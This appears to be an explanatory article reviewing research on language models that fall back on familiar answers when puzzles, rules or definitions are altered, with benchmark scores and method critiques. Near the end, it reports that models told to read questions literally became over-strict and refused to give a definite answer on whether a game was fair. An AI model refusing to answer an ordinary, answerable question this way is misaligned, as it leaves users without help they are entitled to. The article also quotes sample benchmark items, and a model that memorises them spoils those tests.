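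Another question redefines a NAND gate, which normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, so that it outputs 1 only in that case, like an AND gate. Claude openly rejected this definition and used the standard one. This is an error if the scoring requires the prompt's definition, but a user would at least see the disagreement. It is Claude's only listed failure on a redefined operator or gate, so none of the errors behind its 85.7% score was a silent override.

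The percentages look more precise than they are. Judging from them, the definition family had seven questions, so one answer changes a score by 14 points. Claude and GPT each failed one question in that family, and Gemini failed two. Each model answered each question only once.

The totals do not fully agree either. The family scores add up to 28 correct answers each for Claude and GPT, but their overall score of 90% means 27 out of 30. Gemini's overall score implies six failures, but the list of failed questions includes eight for Gemini. The researchers also say that new definitions were the hardest family for all three models, but GPT did slightly worse on hardware terms, and the other two did just as badly on questions with missing information. The test shows that such errors still occurred in models from late 2025, but it is too small to estimate how often.

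### Games in which lava is safe

*Baba Is You* is a puzzle game whose rules are words on the board. Three blocks that read WALL IS STOP make walls solid, and the player can push the blocks apart to walk through the walls. WALL IS YOU gives the player control of the walls. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game to test language models on rules that conflict with ordinary associations, such as "Lava is Safe".

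The test has 45 situations, each with two labelled moves, one that the current rules require and one that the usual associations suggest. For example, if lava lies between the player and the goal but the current rules make it safe, the correct move may be RIGHT, across the lava, while a model that treats lava as dangerous will favour UP, to go around it. The score is the probability of the correct move minus the probability of the familiar one, so a model that gives RIGHT 25% and UP 43% scores −0.18.

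Xu and colleagues presented the rules either in ordinary language or as assignments in code, roughly `rules = {'Wall': 'You'}`. These are the average scores.

| Model | Ordinary language | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Pythia 1.4B | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 0.6B | +0.48 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 8B | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Qwen 32B | +0.09 | +0.25 |
| Llama-3 1B | −0.10 | +0.09 |
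| Llama-3 8B | −0.16 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.18 | +0.29 |

As models got larger, every model family's score fell in ordinary language but rose in code. Llama-3 70B went from favouring the familiar move in ordinary language to favouring the correct one in code.

Code could help by weakening the prior, because a name in code is often just a label, whereas lava in ordinary text is nearly always dangerous. It might also give the instruction more weight, because the lines that follow an assignment normally use the newly assigned value. Xu and colleagues emphasise the first effect, arguing that code strips words of their usual associations.

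But the prompts also differed in the question they posed. In the ordinary-language prompt, the question was which move was correct under the current rules, while in the code prompt it was which action was valid according to a transition function, a formula that turns the current board and a move into the next board. This wording may itself have led the models to calculate the result instead of guessing a sensible move. A cleaner comparison would keep the question and the information the same and change only how the rule is written.

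Another reason for doubt is that Qwen 0.6B had the best score in the table in ordinary language, although such a small model is unlikely to have understood the game best. It may have used a shortcut that happened to favour the correct moves, as very small models may have done in Redefine. The averages also do not show how often each model would have chosen the familiar move.

Writing a task in code does not always help, since models failed badly on the Python exchange and the programs with altered signs, which were also in code. The difference may be that `len` and + have fixed meanings in nearly all the code a model has seen, while "wall" and "lava" do not. If so, code helps with a redefined word only when the word has no strong usual meaning in code.

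Xu and colleagues also had newer models play complete levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of 45 levels with ordinary rules and Gemini 3 Pro solved 62%, but each solved 13% with conflicting rules. People who had watched a tutorial video dropped from 96% to 82%, so the conflicting levels were probably somewhat harder in themselves, but not by enough to explain the models' results.

Both models solved 31% of the conflicting levels when they wrote a Python program to choose the moves instead of listing them directly. Here, too, code helped more where the rules were unusual, raising the share of levels solved by 18 percentage points on the conflicting levels and by 9 to 11 on the ordinary ones.

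The researchers improved results further by training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 paired examples. In these, the same map appeared with contradictory rules, so the model could not predict the right answer from the map alone. The model learned to write a program describing how the current rules worked, and a conventional search program then found the moves. This system solved 76% of the conflicting levels, compared with 60% after ordinary training. Because the search program found the moves, these figures are not directly comparable with those for Claude and Gemini.

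### Rules for invented languages

Some tests show models following rules that they are very unlikely to have seen before. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them, giving no examples of correct output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 replies per model for each rule. These models were all fairly old by late 2026. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

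One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first version, the models just had to write a story. In the second, the prompt listed the pairs, but the models had to write the story in ordinary English. In the third, the prompt presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the models had to write the story in that language. The second version tests whether models use the pairs when the task doesn't call for them, because a model that only repeats unusual material from its prompt would use them there too.

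For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs in the three versions. OLMo-2 and Qwen3 with written reasoning showed similar jumps, so these models responded to the prompt's instructions about the list, not just to the list's presence. Llama-3, a base model not trained to follow instructions, gave results too similar to tell apart in the second and third versions.

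A rule about verbs went more directly against normal usage. The models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. When they were also told that the added verb should have nothing to do with the first, all the models chose less closely related pairs. But they tended to mark fewer verbs correctly, so following one part of the rule more closely may have made them less reliable on another.

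These results show that a model can act on the content of an unfamiliar instruction. They are weaker evidence about whether it can override a familiar answer, because an invented language has no usual answer for each question. The main obstacle is a general preference for normal English. The stories are similar in this way to the programs with new symbols, which most of the tested models handled better than programs in which familiar symbols had swapped meanings. Zimmerman and colleagues also looked mainly for a shift in the right direction, a much lower standard than a correct answer.

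Their translation tasks did have answer keys. In one, the ending *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, and two other endings swap meanings in the same way. The models had to combine about fifteen such rules. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and some produced exact matches.

The hardest task had about seventeen rules and used mostly digits and punctuation marks in place of letters. Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65, where 1 means a perfect match in short runs of characters. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 both had medians of zero.

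## Famous puzzles with an altered condition

Many websites publish famous puzzles with their answers, so a model may have learned both. To test whether it still uses the details of the question, researchers write an *altered item*, a well-known question changed so that its familiar answer is wrong.

### The surgeon and the rabbits

The USC Folklore Archives' *The Sexist Doctor Riddle* records a well-known riddle as a graphic designer told it in 2012. After a car crash, ambulances take a father and son to different hospitals. The doctor about to treat the boy exclaims that operating is impossible because the boy is the doctor's son. How can this be? The doctor is the boy's mother.

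An altered version keeps the same question but describes an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". This leaves nothing to solve, because the prompt already gives their relationship. When the GitHub user simonw (2025) gave it to Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the model replied that the riddle plays on assumptions about gender roles and family structures, then listed "the most common explanations". In a conversation that a user shared online, Mistral AI's chatbot gave the familiar answer. It replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother, contradicting the prompt, and that the riddle challenges the assumption that the surgeon must be male.

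*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alters Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits. The original starts with one newborn pair. A pair cannot breed in its first month, but after that it produces another pair every month, and no rabbits die. Each month's total is therefore the sum of the previous two, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs stays at one.

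An ordinary model correctly answered an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as "trivial" and took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile". Newborn rabbits are temporarily infertile in the original problem, so this one-word change turned the question back into Fibonacci's and led the model to the familiar sequence.

### How researchers altered the puzzles

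Four test sets published in 2025 are large enough to show how often models make such errors.

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to collect and rewrite simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and children's problems. Each new version had to look almost the same but need a different method, not just different numbers. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The set, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text questions and 57 pairs of image questions.

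In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the smallest changes they could to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and called the results Unpuzzles. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

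1. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2.
2. The difference between any two counts therefore stays the same or changes by 3.
3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero too.
4. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so none can ever reach zero, and the answer is no.

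The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic riddles and logic problems for *PHANTOM RECALL*. Jang and colleagues' ReasoningTrap has 164 items. To make 84 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini propose five unusual conditions for each of 220 competition mathematics problems, then used another model and a human reviewer to discard variants that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original. The other 80 are altered logic puzzles based on only ten originals.

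### How often the models failed

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models that appear in at least two of the sets. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on their unaltered puzzles.

| Model | RoR-Bench text, original | RoR-Bench text, altered | Unpuzzles, original | Unpuzzles, altered | Phantom Recall, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 21% | 75% | 20% | 30% |
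| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 22% | 64% | 28% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 77% | 49% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 88% | 60% | – |
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 87% | 60% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 94% | 63% | 58% |
| o3 | – | – | 88% | 74% | 60% |

The newest models in the table date from spring 2025, and they did much better on the altered Unpuzzles than GPT-4o, a 2024 model. There seem to be no results for late-2026 models on any of the four sets, so these percentages don't show how well current systems perform.

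RoR-Bench includes 32 altered text questions that have no solution, such as finding a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. None of the models identified more than 15% of them as unsolvable. But these questions account for only a little of the overall failure, since excluding them would raise o1's score on the altered questions from 30% to about 34% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to about 28%.

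Models that did better on RoR-Bench's original text questions also tended to do better on the altered ones, with a correlation of about 0.72. On the multi-step questions with redefined constants, by contrast, more capable models gave the familiar answer more often. RoR-Bench's image questions look more like this second result. Many of them alter famous optical illusions, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 90% to 19% on these, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues read the replies and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the illusion, which helped with the original question and hurt with the altered one.

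### Which errors came from the original puzzle

To see which wrong answers on Unpuzzles were overrides, Malek and colleagues had four people read the full solutions. They used the word "delirium" for a wrong answer whose solution was nearly identical to that of the original puzzle. This is close to an override as defined here, and it occurred in these shares of the 97 altered puzzles:

- 41% for Gemini 1.5 Pro
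- 32% for GPT-4o
- 23% for o1
- 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Many other wrong answers included assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. With these included, 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers and 32 of o1's 39 showed traces of the original.

The familiar puzzle also influenced some correct answers. With the altered chameleons, o1 went through the original argument about remainders after division by 3, found that it no longer ruled out the chameleons all becoming one colour, and concluded that they could all turn maroon. The conclusion is right, but the argument is incomplete, because removing one obstacle does not prove that the chameleons can get there. o1 never mentioned the simple pairing that proves they can. A test that records only the final answer would count this as a full success.

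To control for familiarity, Malek and colleagues also retold the altered versions of 64 puzzles as different stories. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models did better with the new stories. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors, but even o3 still got a fifth of these supposedly obvious questions wrong. Some of the questions may be harder or less clear than intended. The models may also have matched the new version to the familiar puzzle, since fans who switch to a third team behave like the chameleons. If so, the comparison understates the effect of familiarity.

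### How the condition gets lost

Some models' written reasoning shows how they handled the altered condition. Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns, with examples from Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3.

In the first pattern, the model considers several interpretations of a clear condition and settles on one that restores the original problem, as with the "temporarily infertile" rabbits. In the second, it treats the condition as a mistake by the user. One prompt resembled the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, but stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In the third, the model uses only part of the prompt, usually the last or most prominent part.

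A model can also lose track of a condition during a calculation. In an altered competition problem, *z* was a positive real number, but the model reasoned as if *z* were a complex number with modulus 4.

To check whether the models had noticed the conditions, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt. On the altered logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B with written reasoning noticed the conditions in 96% of attempts but answered only 37% correctly. With reasoning switched off, it noticed them in 84% of attempts but answered 68% correctly. If the judge was reasonably accurate, failure to notice the conditions therefore cannot explain most of the errors.

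They also measured how far the reasoning drifted toward the original solution. A separate program converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then counted a paragraph as contaminated if its numbers were closer to those of the original solution than to those of the altered one:

contamination ratio = contaminated paragraphs ÷ all paragraphs

Accuracy stayed about the same until the ratio reached roughly 40%, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' failed attempts, later paragraphs were more contaminated than earlier ones. This suggests that a model can shift to the familiar solution gradually, as in the example with the speed of light. However, the measure does not distinguish a paragraph that uses the original solution from one that mentions it to reject it.

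### Whether written reasoning helps

Jang and colleagues compared ordinary models with related reasoning models. The first four rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because they show the same model with its reasoning switched off and on. The figures are the percentages of altered logic puzzles that the models answered correctly.

| Model or pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
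| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

Reasoning lowered scores substantially in three of the six rows. But the 80 puzzles are variants of only ten originals, so they are far from independent tests. If each original had eight variants, and reasoning led a model to misread every variant of two originals, the model could lose 20 percentage points. On the 34 altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, each of the six reasoning models also scored lower than its ordinary counterpart, but for four of them the gap was only 3 to 6 points.

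The other test sets do not show the same harm from reasoning. On RoR-Bench's altered text questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score went from 27% to 25% with reasoning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 21% to 24%. On Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used as the reasoning model, scored 58%, against 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The o3 and Gemini 2.5 comparisons are between different models, so the newer or larger one may have done better for other reasons. General ability alone did not determine the scores, since Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, solved 74 of the 149 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 44.

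Across these results, whether reasoning makes overrides worse depends on the model and the puzzle. Turning reasoning off is not a good remedy, as one experiment shows. Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer immediately. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the originals fell from 73% to 29%. To benefit from the shorter limit, a user would have to know in advance that a problem was altered.

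### Unstable answers to a simple question about Alice

A model can also fail on an easy question that has no famous version to mislead it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a problem called Alice in Wonderland. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is one of his sisters.

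The versions differ only in the numbers, so they have the same structure and difficulty. But GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, with 60 attempts at each. Averaged over all versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other ordinary models scored below 40%.

The same models did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls it has, which also has the answer *M* + 1, so they could handle the family relations and the arithmetic separately.

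The experiment measures how unstable a model's method is when irrelevant details change. It gives little evidence of a pull toward one familiar answer, which the surgeon and rabbits puzzles test. A model that always took the obvious shortcut of answering *M* and forgetting Alice would fail on every version, not only those with low scores. On the low-scoring versions, wrong numbers dominated the replies, so taking the most common of several answers would not have helped.

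Reasoning models did better on average but were still unstable. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their accuracy varied widely with the numbers used in the problem. Across three newer versions, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied much less, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen similar problems in training.

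Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have seen the published problem in training. It came out in June 2024, a month after the researchers published the problem, and solved it almost perfectly, but did badly on a very similar version, with both Alice and Bob, that was not yet public. When the researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the published problem, it showed the same pattern. Such training can therefore produce the pattern, although a single month left little time for the problem to reach Claude's training data.

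Once an altered riddle has been widely discussed, such as the version in which the surgeon is the boy's father, a model may have learned that version and its answer too. A correct reply would then reveal little about how the model handles other altered conditions, so a fair retest needs new alterations.

### Familiar stories and hard inferences

An altered puzzle can be harder than the original as well as less familiar. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) separated the two in *Beyond Memorization* by changing the story and the difficulty independently.

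They began with three famous puzzles about what people can infer from each other's knowledge. In Muddy Children, a father announces that at least one of his children has a muddy forehead. The children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and the father repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose there are two children and only the girl is muddy. She sees that her brother is clean, so she knows at once that she is muddy. Once she has said so, her brother knows that he is clean, because otherwise she could not have been sure.

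When all the children can see one another, a simple formula gives the answer. If *k* children are muddy and the father announces that there are at least *q*, the muddy ones know in round *k* − *q* + 1 and the clean ones a round later. In the harder version, each child sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works. The solver has to list the possible combinations of muddy and clean children and rule them out round by round. With ten children of whom at least eight are muddy, as in this experiment, the solver starts with 56 combinations.

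Gabay and colleagues also retold each version through new stories, such as one about gymnasts who want to know whether they have reached a final, but kept the logic and numbers the same. The table gives each model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged over the cases where the correct answer is "yes" and those where it is "no". Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Full view, famous story | Full view, new story | Partial view, famous story | Partial view, new story |
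|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With a full view, a new story barely changed the scores, so these models did not depend on the famous wording. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the type of puzzle and applied its usual solution. But a model that worked out each puzzle from scratch would get the same scores, so the full-view results fit both explanations.

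With a partial view, all four models did much worse even when the story was new, so most of that drop must come from the harder inference. Only GPT-5 scored much lower on the famous stories (0.34) than on the new ones (0.56), as an override would predict. The famous story may have prompted it to use the usual solution where that solution fails. GPT-5-nano did better on the famous stories, so familiarity seems to have helped it. Its very low scores suggest that it often answered "I don't know", which was never correct in the rounds tested.

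The main comparison leaves out five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, because they scored no better than guessing on Muddy Children even with a full view. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, which probably disadvantaged models that did not reason before replying.

### When the question is at fault

The strongest reason to doubt these tests is that some "wrong" answers may come from reasonable readings of badly written questions. A well-known study of school mathematics shows how much this can matter.

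In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. In another test, they added a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than usual. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took this as evidence that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

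Critics soon questioned the results on problems with changed names and numbers. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that nearly all the open models in the study were small. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open-weight models with a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others, and found that the drops in performance were often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset.

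In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test of irrelevant clauses with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

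One rejected clause gave a product's price from the month before, €12, which a reader might take as a price to use. An accepted clause added that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which cannot affect a count. People usually assume that a detail in a question matters, and the models may have treated it as relevant too.

One weakness of the check is that the two models used as checkers accepted very different shares of the clauses, 36% for Claude Opus and 12% for GPT-5.5. Language models may also label a clause ambiguous for the same reason that they are inclined to use it, in which case the filter would remove exactly the items on which they fail. The drop disappeared under both checkers, but human judges would provide better evidence.

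This result does not apply directly to the altered puzzles. In the fruit problem, the familiar calculation is still correct, and the model errs by acting on a clause that should have no effect. This error is closer to over-application than to an override. In the surgeon and rabbit puzzles, the added words determine the answer, and no ordinary reading of "father" allows the surgeon to be the boy's mother.

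Other altered items are less clear. In one Phantom Recall riddle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. In the usual version the river is frozen. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the open question too loose and changed it to ask whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The dog is more likely bald, because the heat rules out ice and a bald dog has no fur to get wet, but few people would call this a test of careful reading.

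In Chinese, the altered phrase in the two-car question clearly means that the cars drive away from each other. The English translation has them travel in "opposite directions", which can also describe cars driving toward each other. Yan and colleagues note that o1 fails on the English version too, but the familiar answer fits a fair reading of that wording. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reused the text questions and kept the prompts in Chinese to preserve their intent.

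Nobody seems to have filtered the four puzzle sets the way the rerun filtered its clauses, though their designers did take precautions. Six moderators checked the items in RoR-Bench, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote a riddle whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. Jang and colleagues added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution" where a change had left several plausible answers. The strongest evidence against ambiguity as a full explanation is that every model did better on the new-story version of Unpuzzles, even though any ambiguity in the logic should survive the change of story.

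A model might also understand the altered condition but suspect that the user mistyped it. This is a reasonable guess when a question differs from a famous puzzle by one word, and people make such corrections too. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a statement that the questions were correct and should be taken literally. The average score gap between the original and altered text questions shrank only from 52 to 47 percentage points. o1's score on altered questions rose from 30% to 41%, so suspected typos may explain some of its errors but not most.

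The same instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original questions from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, when a puzzle asked whether a game was fair, the models questioned the definition of "fairness" and refused to give a definite answer.

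## The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. As Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

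Four days after the post, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which he asked each model the same question. On a single try, 42 chose walking and 11 chose driving. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 3. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

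The models also had to give a reason. The usual reason for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking. Some correct choices also had poor reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking.

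Wunderlich also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs.

A perfect score does not prove that a model took the car into account, because a model that always recommends driving would also get one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, was right ten times out of ten, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. A paired test would check whether a model always recommends driving by adding a trip that doesn't need the car.

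### Why an implied condition is relevant

The question about π states its unusual value, but the car wash question leaves the reader to infer from the goal that the car must be there. Recommending a walk is better called a *miss*, in which the model gives the familiar answer and fails to apply a condition that follows from the goal. It is not an override in the strict sense, because the model has not gone against anything the task states or shows.

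The car wash question still helps explain failures on tasks that state their conditions, because in both a familiar answer competes with the one the task requires. A tester can also add the missing condition to the question in a few words. Errors that then disappear were probably failures to infer the condition, while those that remain are overrides, where the model gives the familiar answer despite the stated condition.

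### How distance and the need for the car combine

Li and colleagues measured this competition in seven open-weight models. They calculated the log-odds of "walk" versus "drive" as the next word, with positive values favouring walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the best choice does depend on distance.

A model that applied the condition fully would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Its curve would stay below zero and be roughly flat. None of the seven models produced a flat curve. The need for the car lowered the whole curve, but the preference for walking still faded with distance much as it did for the coffee shop, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The table shows five of the models.

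| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance for driving to coffee shop | Shortest distance for driving to car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need for the car lowered the curves of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B by almost the same amount, an average of 2.4 and 2.5, which multiplies the odds of driving by about 11 and 12. But Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured walking short distances, so at 100 metres it still favoured walking to the car wash by about 9 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B started close to even, so a similar shift was enough to make it favour driving, the correct answer. The additive log-odds formula predicts this pattern, which suggests that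 GPT-OSS-120B succeeded because its prior was weaker.

The same pattern appeared when the user needed petrol or a new tyre. In a further test, six of the models were asked whether to carry a large purchase home. Four chose correctly at every distance, although their curves still followed the control. A condition that only shifts the curve can therefore still lead to the right answer at every distance.

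These probabilities do not always match a model's written replies. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings of the 100-metre question, but in Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give its reasoning, it was right only once in ten runs.

### Which implied conditions are hardest

To test other situations, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. It combines four misleading cues (nearness, speed, low price and a name that sounds right) with five kinds of implied condition. Fourteen models gave free-form answers, and a language model graded them. The table gives average accuracy on the 142 basic prompts in which a condition applied.

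| Implied condition | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | A car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The chosen means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The step or timing must be right | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |

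Scores on the car wash type ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This type may be difficult because nothing in the prompt looks like an obstacle. A flat tyre or a heavy sofa suggests a problem by itself, but a dirty car does not suggest that walking would fail.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found the same weakness with 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. In one, the user's boat needs repairs, and the model is asked whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Eight models averaged 40.0% on questions of this type, tied for the lowest of any category. GPT-4o got none of them right, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. The best score on all 100 questions was 80.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

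The results for single categories are imprecise. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported total of 300 answers per model implies three. With five questions in a category, each model's score would be based on 15 answers. Extended thinking appeared to lower Opus 4.6's score on car wash questions by 6.7 percentage points, or one answer out of 15.

### How to score both versions of a question

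To score CORE-100, their later set of 100 closely matched pairs, Li and colleagues use two quantities:

- p_A is how often a model chooses the option that the condition requires when the condition holds.
- p_R is how often it chooses that same option when the condition is absent, which is over-application.

The difference between them is the model's *selectivity*:

selectivity = p_A − p_R

A model that always responds correctly to the condition scores 1, or 100 percentage points, and one whose answers don't depend on the condition scores 0, whichever option it chooses more often.

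The same quantities show how much a one-sided test flatters a model:

1. Accuracy when the condition holds is p_A. A one-sided test reports only this figure.
2. Accuracy when the condition is absent is 1 − p_R.
3. The average over both versions is (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2.
4. Subtracting this average from p_A gives (p_A + p_R − 1)/2.
5. The miss rate is 1 − p_A, so the result can also be written as follows:

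excess of one-sided accuracy = (over-application − misses)/2

GPT-5.4 chose the option the condition requires in 91.6% of its answers when the condition held and in 30.6% when it did not, so its selectivity is 91.6 − 30.6 = 61.0 points. It failed to choose that option in 8.4% of its answers when the condition held, so the excess is (30.6 − 8.4)/2 = 11.1 points. Testing only the version where the condition holds would give an accuracy of 91.6%, but the average over both versions is 80.5%.

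Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would get a perfect score on a one-sided test. But it over-applied the condition 18.4% of the time. Its selectivity is 100 − 18.4 = 81.6 points, its excess is (18.4 − 0)/2 = 9.2 points, and its average accuracy is 90.8%.

The next table gives the results for eight of the ten models, which the researchers tested in July 2026. Selectivity and excess are in percentage points. The last column gives accuracy when the prompt also states the condition.

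| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Excess | Correct with condition stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 | 5.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 | 8.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 81.6 | 9.2 | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.4 | 8.3 | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 65.2 | 7.5 | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 | 5.6 | 98.4% |
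| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 | 11.1 | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 | 9.9 | 96.7% |

Pairing also changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 beats Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B when the condition holds, but both are more selective.

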